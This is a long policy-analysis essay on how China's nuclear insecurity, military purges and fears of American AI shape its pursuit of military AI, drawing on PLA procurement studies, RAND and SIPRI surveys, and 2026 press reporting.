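Some states may take more risks with nuclear AI than others, and Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that this depends mainly on how confident they are in their second-strike capability. A government that is sure it can retaliate after an attack has little to gain from faster warning or automated decisions, but one that expects to lose its weapons in the first half-hour may accept software it does not fully trust, because waiting seems more dangerous.

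Horowitz adds that people often trust a technology more or less than its quality warrants. When it is new, users may expect too much and stop looking for errors, a tendency known as automation bias. Later they may trust it too little, even after it has improved. An insecure nuclear state that adopts AI while the technology is new therefore runs two risks, because it needs the system badly and overestimates it.

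There are good arguments on the other side. Armed forces want reliable equipment and test it strictly, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Software that recognizes a launch sooner could also give a leader more time to think. This could ease fears if the leader used the extra minutes to wait for radar confirmation, but not if planners used them to set an earlier deadline for launching.

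China fits the first half of Horowitz's argument well. Wu found China's ability to retaliate far from assured, and Chinese experts have worried about it since the 1990s. The second half is harder to confirm, because China's tight political control counts against it and nobody outside China knows what software its warning centres use. Horowitz concedes that the use of AI in nuclear forces is too recent for an empirical test.

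If China takes risks with AI because it feels insecure about its second strike, it should have less reason to do so as its silos, warheads and submarines make its deterrent more secure. Kristensen and colleagues similarly suggest that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less likely to overreact. If China instead relies more heavily on automated warning as its arsenal grows, insecurity about its second strike will be a poor explanation.

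### Other reasons for a larger arsenal

Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the build-up has a single cause. They list several possible reasons, including protection against a first strike, American missile defences, a better balance between silos and mobile launchers, and national prestige.

The evidence that China is trying to match the American arsenal is weak. The highest US projection was about 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, less than half of today's American stockpile, and the Pentagon has not repeated it since 2022. Cheng thinks parity is probably not China's goal. Status may still matter, since a country can want to be seen as a great power without wanting as many warheads as its rival. In December 2012, less than three weeks after taking power, Xi told the generals in charge of China's missiles that their force was a "pillar of our status as a great power".

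Coercion better explains some of the newer weapons. The Pentagon believes China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, and considers the DF-26 missile well suited to carry one. The DF-26 can reach American bases on Guam but not the continental United States. A country that wanted only to retaliate against cities would have little use for a small, precise warhead. China could use it to threaten limited nuclear strikes in a regional war, although Cheng thinks Beijing also wants such weapons to deter the United States from using its own.

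A larger arsenal could also make it riskier for the United States to threaten nuclear escalation in a war over Taiwan. If Washington cannot make that threat without endangering its own cities, the outcome depends more on the conventional forces near the island, where China is strongest. Saunders and Logan argue in *Implications of the PLA's Nuclear Expansion and Modernization for China's Crisis Behavior* that the build-up has this effect. They add that if the United States openly accepted mutual vulnerability, the risk of nuclear war might fall, but China might feel freer to use force below the nuclear level.

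The Pentagon sees this motive in one of the PLA's goals for 2027, "strategic counterbalance". It takes the phrase to mean that the PLA, seeing itself as weaker than the United States, needs a stronger deterrent to limit American involvement in a war. This is an American interpretation of a Chinese slogan, but it fits what Xi told the missile generals in 2012, when he asked them to plan for military intervention by a "powerful enemy", the usual Chinese phrase for the United States.

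It is hard to tell whether China is expanding its nuclear force to survive an attack or to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, because only a force that could survive an attack would keep the United States out. A country that wanted its force to survive would build warning satellites, radars and inland silos, whatever it planned to do afterwards. Low-yield regional weapons are less useful for survival and are clearer evidence of planning for a war over Taiwan. Fear of surprise attack therefore explains China's investment in early warning better than it explains the build-up as a whole.

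Early warning counterstrike requires Xi to leave armed missiles with crews who can fire them within minutes, which is harder for him because he distrusts his officers. In July 2023 he removed the Rocket Force's commander and its political commissar and replaced them with men from the navy and the air force. The new commander, Wang Houbin, has since been purged as well.

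## AI for conventional forces and commanders since 2020

The PLA has published far more about AI for conventional war than about AI for nuclear weapons. Since 2020 it has sought software to find ships and submarines, match weapons to targets, influence foreign publics and advise commanders. Some of this software would make a surprise attack on China harder, but much of it would be at least as useful in a war over Taiwan, or to leaders who doubt their own officers.

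### What the PLA asked companies to supply

The most detailed evidence comes from the PLA's own invitations to suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these requests out of a larger collection of procurement documents. The model also translated the requests, and the researchers then read many of them by hand and consulted the Chinese originals.

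CSET counted a PLA request as AI-related if it might involve AI software, hardware that could run it, or the collection and processing of data. This broad definition includes much ordinary computing. The study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles, satellites and chips to later work. Many budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, so the PLA was probably trying out prototypes. CSET found no requests for major weapon systems.

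The requests do not prove that working systems exist. The collection contains no classified documents, which may be why none of CSET's examples concerns nuclear command or warning of a missile attack. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by purpose, because many were vague or had several purposes, so their study cannot show whether the PLA sought more help with warning or with attack. Their interpretation is also hard to check, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

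For senior commanders, the PLA wanted decision-support systems that collect news, social media posts and business data and use them to forecast unrest, political tension and natural disasters. It also wanted software to help set military objectives and allocate resources. It requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

### Warning, attack and influence

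Most of the systems CSET describes are useful for both defence and attack. The uses in this table are mostly inferred from what each technology can do.

| What the PLA sought | Use against surprise | Use in attack or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of submarines in sonar data | Detecting a submarine near China's coast | Hunting submarines around Taiwan |
| Records of normal ship traffic and ocean conditions | Noticing unusual movements | Improving sonar for a naval campaign |
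| Software that combines satellite, radar and video data | Confirming a faint sighting | Giving missiles an accurate position |
| Forecasts of political events | Seeing a crisis coming | Choosing when to act |
| Calculation of satellite orbits | Knowing when satellites pass overhead | Aiming at satellites |
| A library of fake video and audio | None apparent | Deceiving foreign or domestic audiences |

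The requests about submarines come closest to showing fear of an opponent the PLA cannot see. Quiet American submarines can fire cruise missiles from near China's coast with little warning. The PLA asked for software to recognize submarines by their sound and to build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. It also wanted models of the sea. Sound bends as it passes between warm and cold water, so a submarine can hide below a thermocline, a layer where the temperature changes quickly with depth. An operator who knows where these layers lie and what the sea normally sounds like is more likely to notice a submarine.

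The same submarines could sink the ships carrying an invasion force to Taiwan, and CSET links the requests to such a war. The PLA also sought AI to help its torpedoes home in on targets, so it wants to sink submarines as well as detect them. CSET's examples do not show whether the PLA plans to use this software in the protected waters of China's own missile submarines, where it would guard the nuclear deterrent, or near Taiwan, where it would clear a path for an invasion.

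Sensor fusion is just as hard to classify. CSET tried to separate targeting from surveillance by looking for the word "target" or a demand for very accurate data. But the Chinese word for a target, *mubiao*, can also mean any object, and Probasco and colleagues caution that some of the requests about space may concern routine observation.

The requests for deepfakes, or convincing fake video and audio, have much less to do with surprise. One system would collect material in at least ten languages and let operators replace a person's face in a video. Another would use a language model to study people's online activity and find ways to influence them. Some equipment was for use inside China, including portable deepfake systems for Tibet. The PLA also asked for software that detects deepfakes, which could protect it from an enemy's deception in a crisis.

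For cyber operations, the PLA requested a platform to hunt for intruders on a network and trace them to their source. It also requested software to test encryption methods, apparently including MISTY1, which Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. CSET suggests that the PLA may want to read old encrypted messages as well as current ones.

### What PLA researchers write about

Chinese military journals show a similar mixture of defence and attack. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles for RAND, a US research organisation. The articles appeared between January 2024 and July 2025 in official media and in 16 journals that publish PLA-affiliated researchers. Many dealt with the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

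Two authors from an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for Taiwan, proposed a method that works much like a taxi app. Commanders would publish and update a list of targets. Software would compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do and assign one to each target. Assigning weapons quickly would help an air-defence brigade shoot down incoming missiles, but it would also help the PLA hit many targets at the start of a war.

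Software that predicts an opponent's intentions has a clearer defensive use. In 2022, four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University worked on ways to judge what an unmanned craft is about to do. A commander who can tell early whether a drone is scouting, attacking or acting as a decoy is harder to surprise and less likely to waste missiles.

Some of these writers do fear American AI. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that a "hegemonic country" with many autonomous weapons would intervene more readily in other regions. That could mean American help for Taiwan, but the warning was not specifically about a disarming strike on China. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the same university, wrote in 2025 of opening a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries. PLA writers had earlier feared that China would be the one left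 behind by such a gap.

Wang and colleagues found no evidence in PLA publications that the armed forces had used AI to speed up combat decisions or to make groups of machines fight together, but they found many accounts of its use in warehouses and training. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that the National University of Defense Technology had tested software that let one person control more than 200 drones. This is evidence of a working prototype, but it does not show that combat units have the system.

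The RAND study found little discussion of how AI might escalate a conflict, but PLA researchers may discuss this in classified journals or leave it to civilian experts. The study also sometimes relied on abstracts because full articles were unavailable, and it had no good way of judging which articles influenced anyone.

### Missiles, bombers and drones

Reports about AI in particular weapons need even more caution. Saalman's 2026 survey for SIPRI covers weapons that can carry nuclear warheads, along with drones and satellites that could support nuclear forces. Its evidence ranges from contracts and tests to guesses about what AI could add.

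| System | Reported tests, contracts or research | Possible or alleged uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| DF-26 missile | No specific AI project | Recognizing moving ships |
| Hypersonic gliders | Research on predicting a glider's course | Steering and evading interceptors |
| H-6N and H-20 bombers | No specific AI project | Combining sensor data and advising crews |
| CJ-10 cruise missile | No specific AI project | Targeting, manoeuvre and stealth |
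| GJ-11 attack drone | A test model | Flying missions independently |
| Drone swarms | Contracts in 2020 for control software, communications and collision sensors | Coordinated attacks |
| Underwater drones | Orders in 2020 for autonomous craft | Guarding chokepoints alongside crewed vessels |

The survey's summary lists the DF-26 and both bombers among the systems in which China has integrated such functions, but the detailed entries are more tentative. According to them, AI "would" help the DF-26 hit moving ships, and the bombers "may" contain some AI. Saalman qualifies even the CJ-10's ability to carry a nuclear warhead with "purportedly."

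Recognizing moving ships would be more useful for keeping American aircraft carriers away from Taiwan than for retaliating against cities. The JL-2 and JL-3 submarine missiles, which are mainly for retaliation, do not appear in Chinese discussions of AI, according to Saalman. AI may be of little use for ballistic missiles aimed at cities.

The research on gliders fits fear of surprise attack better. It took place at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy, and predicting a glider's course gives a defender more time to react and a better chance of stopping it. It is harder to tell whether the same fear explains China's use of AI on satellites. In May 2022 a Chinese satellite with AI reportedly tracked the American carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which would be useful both for warning of an attack and for making one.

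### Inexperienced or disloyal officers

The PLA has doubted its commanders' abilities for years. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces and deal with the unexpected. Few have fought in a war, because China's last major one was against Vietnam in 1979. The US think tank FPRI (2025) argues that China uses AI war games and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience.

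Probasco and colleagues believe that decision-support systems are especially important to the PLA for this reason. In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul make the related argument that China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command and may use AI to compensate. The procurement requests alone cannot establish this motive. The United States, Israel and Ukraine also have decision-support systems, though their officers have far more experience of war than the PLA's.

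An inexperienced commander needs software that gives advice, such as a list of options and their likely results, while a leader who suspects disloyalty wants software that watches officers or controls forces without relying on them. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that continued corruption among senior officers could lead the PLA to seek AI for command as a way around potential disloyalty.

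The requests for surveillance software may be the most direct evidence of distrust. The PLA sought one tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people and another to search their payment records for signs of gambling. It also wanted to score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they had registered on. CSET could not tell whether the targets were soldiers, civilians or foreign spies. If they were soldiers, the PLA wanted to use AI to watch its own ranks, although any army worries that people with gambling debts are easy to blackmail.

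Fear of surprise and distrust of officers can lead to opposite ways of organizing command. A surprise attack would probably cut some units off from headquarters, so their officers would need permission to act alone. Western armies call this mission command, in which superiors say what they want done and the officer on the spot decides how to do it. RAND (2026) expects that if Beijing trusted its officers with such authority, the PLA would decide faster and attacks on its command system would do less damage. A leadership that does not trust its officers will prefer central control, and AI makes it easier to direct many units from one place. But central control depends on communications that an enemy would attack early in a war.

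### The purges

Xi's distrust is clearest in the number of senior officers he has removed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted more than 100 removals between 2022 and February 2026, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine generals, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Channel NewsAsia's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair* describes the expulsions as the largest single purge of senior officers since China's reform era began.

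On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. Zhang was one of the few senior officers with combat experience, gained in border clashes with Vietnam. China's legislature removed both men from the state commission on 28 August. Mahmud (2026) reported in *China removes 2 top generals from highest military body* that the PLA's newspaper had accused them that week of undermining Xi's authority and doing "immense damage" to combat effectiveness.

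Fakti's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*, a Bulgarian news report based on Reuters, notes that the purges also removed procurement and equipment officers in 2023. Li Shangfu, a defence minister removed that year, had previously run the Central Military Commission's equipment department. If the military cannot trust the officers who buy its weapons, it will find it harder to know whether an expensive AI system works.

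### The PLA's newspaper and the commander's decision

Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, argues that Xi's purges and his pursuit of military AI both result from his difficulty in controlling an army whose competence he doubts (Lim 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). In Lim's account, Xi removes commanders he distrusts and hopes that machines will make up for the loss. Lim sees this as contradicting the PLA's newspaper, which insists that machines cannot replace experienced commanders.

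Lim searched for Chinese keywords and phrases placed near one another in more than 145,000 articles that *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper's usual reason was that only a person can bear responsibility for war. It defended human command in the language of military operations more than 20 times as often as in the language of party control.

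Most of this increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and those linking AI with command roughly tripled. Affirmations of the commander's authority grew only slightly faster, 3.4-fold, so the figures do not show much additional alarm about AI.

Lim concludes that if AI is taking over from weakened commanders, the leadership is imposing this on an institution that publicly opposes it. But *PLA Daily* belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so its articles are poor evidence of resistance to him. They may just as well mean that he has no plan to let software make the final decision. The newspaper's position also fits the more modest claim that AI can help a weak commander by suggesting a better plan while leaving the choice to the officer.

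The purges also came too late to have started the PLA's interest in AI for command, though they may have strengthened it. The Joint Staff Department called for AI in command in August 2016, seven years before Xi replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, and the requests CSET studied predate the fall of Zhang and Liu. Doubts about officers' competence are older than the purges and could have shaped those requests.

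Lim's view that Xi is willing to leave top posts empty has held up better. Lim wrote in August 2026 that one meeting of the party's Central Committee would be enough to refill the commission. The Central Committee met in October and promoted Zhang Shengmin, formerly the armed forces' chief anti-corruption official, to the Politburo, but left him and Xi as the only members of the seven-seat commission, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* This shows that Xi tolerates the vacancies, but not that he expects AI to fill them.

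### False reports and bad data

The purges could also damage the software that is supposed to compensate for poor commanders. Decision-support systems need information about which units are ready, what supplies they have and how well they performed in exercises. Much of this comes from officers' reports. Lim argues that officers who have seen their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear, and that the software will learn from these reports.

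More data does not solve this problem. Suppose ten brigades have 100 vehicles each, and 70 in each brigade work. If their reports contain random mistakes, some will be too high and others too low, so the total will be about right. But if every commander reports 90, the total will be 900 instead of 700, and software will approve a plan that needs 800 vehicles even though the brigades cannot carry it out.

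The leadership knows that units exaggerate. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* mentioned data fabrication in 24 articles in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. It also wrote often about the quality of data for AI, but Lim found no article that linked the two by explaining that fear of punishment could corrupt the data. Officers may still have noticed the problem, because editors could hardly print an explanation that blamed Xi's own campaign.

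Lim recognizes that the danger is much smaller for systems that use sensors. A sonar recording of a submarine does not depend on whether an officer is afraid. Officers' fear of reporting honestly would therefore do more harm to software that advises commanders than to software that detects attacks. The leadership could also rely less on reports by collecting data directly from equipment, and PLA units already use AI to manage their warehouses.

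### Data, testing and trust

Chinese experts had identified many of these difficulties earlier. CSET's 2024 study of 59 articles published from 2020 to 2022 described problems with data, sensors, networks, testing and common standards. By 2023 and 2024 the PLA was spending money to address some of these problems. Its requests included data storage for ocean research, software to carry information between different networks, and tools to find hidden weaknesses in computer systems.

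The PLA still lacks realistic data. The articles in the RAND study report shortages for underwater operations and complex air combat. The articles propose collecting more data in varied conditions, using common methods of measurement and creating artificial examples. Researchers are also designing smaller models that can learn from fewer examples.

The shortage also makes testing difficult. The PLA can check whether a program recognizes a ship by looking at the ship, but it has no recent war against which to check software that recommends a campaign plan. Short contracts let units discard bad prototypes quickly, but a demonstration after a few months is weak evidence of how a system would perform under attack.

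Newer articles also discuss the risk that commanders will trust software too much. In an "information cocoon", a program keeps presenting the kinds of information it has learned to rank as important, and the commander stops looking for anything else. The commander could then miss an unfamiliar kind of attack. Software bought partly to prevent surprise could therefore cause the missed attack that Saalman's Chinese authors feared. PLA writers also warn that language models can invent facts.

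Proposals include more training in AI, standard courses and practice with real cases. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that users must understand what AI cannot do, because the software cannot take responsibility for its advice. This requirement makes it harder to use AI to compensate for weak officers, since an officer who cannot judge a situation will also struggle to judge a computer's assessment of it.

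The PLA now has more suppliers. CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found 1,560 different winners. But 11 of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. Many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excluded some of the newest AI companies.

### Advanced chips

The United States tightened its controls on exports of semiconductor technology to China in 2022. Datenna (2024), a commercial data firm, found that the number of AI chips acquired by organisations tied to the PLA did not fall significantly afterwards. These organisations could have switched to weaker chips without the number falling. CSET found that in 2023 and 2024 the PLA was still seeking advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. The PLA also wanted to use language models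 trained on American chips, including models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser export controls would help the PLA build and use military AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) also uses PLA procurement documents to argue for restrictions. The documents are good evidence that the PLA wants American chips, but weaker evidence of how many it obtained.

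A shortage of computing power would affect some systems more than others. Large language models and forecasts of conditions across whole oceans need a great deal of it, while a program that recognizes one type of sound or radar signal may need very little. Export controls are therefore likely to hold back software that advises senior commanders more than many of the programs that could help detect an attack.

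### Xi's instructions in July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Xi led a study session on modernizing the armed forces for the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body. He called for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technologies and for the PLA to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He also wanted tests that resemble combat and better supervision of major projects, which suggests that he knows about the problems with testing and corruption.

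Xi gave these orders himself, but they reveal little about his motive. He told the PLA to meet its goals for 2027 and defend China's sovereignty, security and development interests. Xinhua's account does not mention the United States, nuclear weapons or a surprise attack.

In Xinhua's longer Chinese report, Xi first calls for the armed forces to always obey the party and for the fight against corruption to continue, then turns to AI. He presents loyalty and technology as separate tasks, and nothing in the report suggests that he sees AI as a remedy for disloyal officers.

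## Fear that American AI could expose China's missiles, 2020–2026

While the PLA sought AI for its own commanders, Chinese researchers were also studying how American AI could threaten China's nuclear forces. Li Xiang had warned that software could learn the routes and firing positions of China's mobile launchers from satellite images. From 2020, other Chinese writers extended this worry to drones, submarines and computer networks. Their work shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but specialists disagree about whether AI could make a disarming strike possible.

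### Drone swarms

In July 2021 *PLA Daily* published an opinion article on drone swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate their own movements. According to China Brief, the article described swarms that could get through several layers of air defence and strike first at China's launchers, warning systems and command links. The attacker would gain "unilaterally assured destruction". The phrase adapts mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, whereas after a successful swarm attack only the attacker could do so.

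An air-defence unit has a limited number of missiles, so a large enough swarm will get some drones through. AI would let the drones divide their targets among themselves and adjust when the defenders shot some down.

Some Chinese experts doubted that drone swarms could disarm a nuclear power. A drone with a conventional warhead cannot do much damage to a reinforced silo, and it has a shorter range than a ballistic missile. It would also have difficulty finding launchers in mountain caves and other remote places.

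These objections apply more to missiles than to the equipment that supports them. A radar or an antenna stands in the open, and a small explosive charge can disable it. A drone swarm that could not damage a silo might still delay a warning or an order to fire, if the drones could get close enough.

### Tracking submarines

China has six nuclear-armed missile submarines, compared with 14 American ones, and China's perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. In December 2024, a scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing said this was why Chinese researchers study how AI might affect submarines' survival.

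Chinese writers describe a danger from unmanned underwater craft, which could wait at the narrow passages a submarine must use to reach its patrol area, recognize the submarine, follow it continuously and keep it out of certain waters. They also see an opportunity, because such craft are fairly cheap and China could deploy large numbers of them against other countries' submarines.

Other Chinese experts reply that no country could deploy enough craft to cover the sea. That argument is more reassuring for the United States, whose submarines can hide in the open ocean, than for China. To threaten the continental United States, Chinese submarines based in the South China Sea would first have to leave it through straits that an opponent could watch.

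China Brief cites the same 2020 journal for the sceptics on swarms and the sceptics on submarines, so it may be describing only a few authors.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks

An attacker could use a cyberattack to weaken China's deterrent without locating its missile launchers. Chinese analysts expect AI to search large systems for weaknesses, including undiscovered flaws, and to produce malware that rewrites its own code to avoid detection. In 2021, analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that such attacks could "paralyze" nuclear weapons systems so quickly that they would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

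If a command network failed during a confrontation with the United States, Chinese leaders would have little time to decide whether the cause was a technical fault, an intrusion by a third party or the start of an attack. The analysts thought the problem would be worse for a country that planned to launch on warning, because it would have only minutes to decide.

Chinese experts cite efforts by the Bush and Obama administrations to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme through cyberattacks as evidence that this danger is more than theoretical. A 2021 article in China's *Journal of Intelligence* recommended backup networks, defences designed for particular facilities, and layouts that an intruder would find harder to predict and map. AI can also help defenders look for flaws before an attacker finds them.

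A March 2025 publication from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies argued that using AI in the American nuclear command system would make the United States better at striking China's nuclear forces, and so threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It predicted that China would respond with more mobile missiles that were better at getting past defences.

### The New York Times investigation

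On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published an investigation by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent. Buckley had reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies and interviewed experts and former US officials. Chinese researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to Stanciuc's summary, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026).

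Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears the United States could strike as soon as any weapon left its hiding place or began to move. A launcher inside a tunnel is hard to destroy but may become trapped, while one that comes out can escape only if the attacker is slow. Faster tracking would make it more dangerous to leave the tunnel, and launchers that stayed inside could still be trapped.

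The newspaper also reported that China's missile force closely watches US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces and has said it wants to use AI to improve its decision-making. Chinese analysts also study how the United States uses AI to coordinate conventional forces and choose targets. The American lead in advanced chips adds to their worry.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that these risks carry considerable weight in China's strategic thinking. Sun thinks China has to assess whether the United States might, in an extreme case, combine AI-assisted reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's retaliation. Chinese writers already feared the combination of precision strikes and missile defence before 2014. Finding the missiles had been the hardest part of such an attack, and AI improves the chance of doing so.

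The studies that Buckley quotes deal much more directly with nuclear war than most of the 904 works that Saalman reviewed in 2018, so they are better evidence that Chinese researchers fear a disarming strike. They are still not evidence of a decision by the leadership. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the investigation includes no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate China's missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones.

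According to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the investigation, Xi began to expand the nuclear force about ten years ago so that enough missiles would survive a first strike. The fear of being disarmed may have driven the expansion from the start. Recent studies of American AI came too late to have prompted it, but they could help explain why it continues.

### The 90-second scenario

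According to the investigation, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision-making process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less if it built in AI and other technologies. The 90-second figure is hypothetical and was not measured on an existing American system.

Clubic, a French technology site, explains that the time would be saved before the launch order, when staff collect sensor data, interpret it and prepare options. Software could speed up each of these tasks, but a person would still make the decision. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research group, told the newspaper that nobody was handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI would now shape all the information about whether to launch.

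Faster American decisions could endanger China's missiles more when the missiles are exposed only briefly. Otherwise, saving a quarter of an hour would gain little for a government planning a surprise attack, because it can deliberate for weeks before it fires.

Suppose a Chinese launcher is in the open for 25 minutes and American sensors take 2 minutes to recognize it. If the decision to strike takes 15 minutes and a weapon fired from nearby takes 10 to arrive, the strike is 2 minutes too late. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the strike arrives after 13.5 minutes, while the launcher is still there. An intercontinental missile, which needs about half an hour to reach China, would be too late in both cases.

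Even this example fits conventional weapons better than nuclear ones, because a president is unlikely to authorize nuclear strikes on one launcher at a time. The scenario therefore seems most relevant to a conventional war in which American forces hunt for launchers, or to an American response to a warning of a Chinese attack.

In the second case, speed is also dangerous for the United States, which would have less time to notice a mistake. In 2026 two PLA institutes warned of this kind of danger in China's own forces, saying that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who has discussed nuclear weapons and AI with Chinese researchers, told the newspaper that nuclear weapons were among the most likely ways for AI to cause a catastrophe.

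### Chen Yixin and the Iran war

Two months before the New York Times investigation, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the risks of AI. It appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls the article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

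The last of six AI risks Chen listed was that AI would fundamentally change war. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* quotes him as writing that whoever used algorithms to sense more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely would hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example was the war that the United States and Israel had launched against Iran earlier that year. He wrote that AI had helped to combine intelligence, recognize targets and support decisions there, and was moving from a supporting role to a "key role".

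The opening of that war resembled the attack that Chinese nuclear planners fear. According to NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), the first American move was in cyberspace. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR that Israel had located Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, by hacking traffic cameras in Tehran. An Israeli journalist thought it very likely that Israel had used advanced software to combine data from many sources.

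Finding a leader in a capital full of cameras is much easier than finding a missile launcher in the mountains, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The attackers also relied on simple deception. Israeli generals moved their cars from their usual parking places, and American aircraft parked in southern Israel to draw attention away from the base that Israeli jets would use. A defender can use similar tricks to protect its missiles.

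Chen's article is stronger evidence than a journal paper because he is a minister, but he runs China's intelligence service and secret police, not its nuclear forces. None of the six risks he listed is specifically about nuclear weapons, and he put threats to the party's political security first. He also urged China to seize the opportunities AI offers, so his article shows ambition as well as fear.

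Chen's second risk is closer to what Chinese nuclear analysts had written about cyberattacks. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities and warned of serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

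### What a disarming strike requires

An attacker trying to disarm China would have to succeed at several difficult tasks at the same time. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six and argues that AI could make many of them easier.

| Task | Main obstacle | What AI might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | The defender may fire before the attack arrives | Finding software flaws that confuse or delay the warning |
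| Destroy the submarines | They are hidden in a vast ocean | Better satellites and underwater drones |
| Destroy the mobile launchers | They hide and keep moving | Nearly continuous radar images from space |
| Destroy the silos | Each needs an almost direct hit | More precise missiles |
| Stop the missiles that survive | An interceptor may cost more than a missile | Cheaper interceptors |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Fallout could kill tens of millions of people | Accurate weapons with small warheads |

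An attacker would have to destroy China's missiles as well as find them. A satellite network that finds every launcher is of little use if China fires its silo-based missiles before the attack arrives.

### Why a disarming strike remains hard

In an 80,000 Hours interview about their *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued that AI is unlikely to make such a strike reliable soon. An attacker could try to destroy every weapon, disable the command system so that surviving weapons could not fire, or stop the missiles in flight.

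Submarines are their strongest example. Seawater blocks radar and most other radiation, so a searcher must rely mainly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it. The sea is also full of other noise, which is increasing as shipping grows. Modern submarines are so quiet that two sometimes collide because neither detected the other.

AI could look for faint patterns across sonar recordings, magnetic measurements and satellite radar images of a submarine's wake. Winter-Levy doubts this would be enough. Searching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, most of which have limited endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's judgment that missile submarines will remain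 reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond.

This case is weaker for China than for the United States. Winter-Levy acknowledges that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. China's submarines have much the same disadvantages today. But Winter-Levy expects China to use its own underwater sensors to protect submarines that stay close to home.

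Crews can also hide mobile launchers, for example under netting or bridges, and an attacker would need to know the location of every launcher at the moment of the strike.

Lalwani also imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. A president would have good reason to doubt this. Engineers can test the system on known launchers in peacetime, but nobody can rehearse a full attack on a country that is trying to hide its weapons. If the system were wrong about even a few of them, China could use the surviving weapons to strike American cities.

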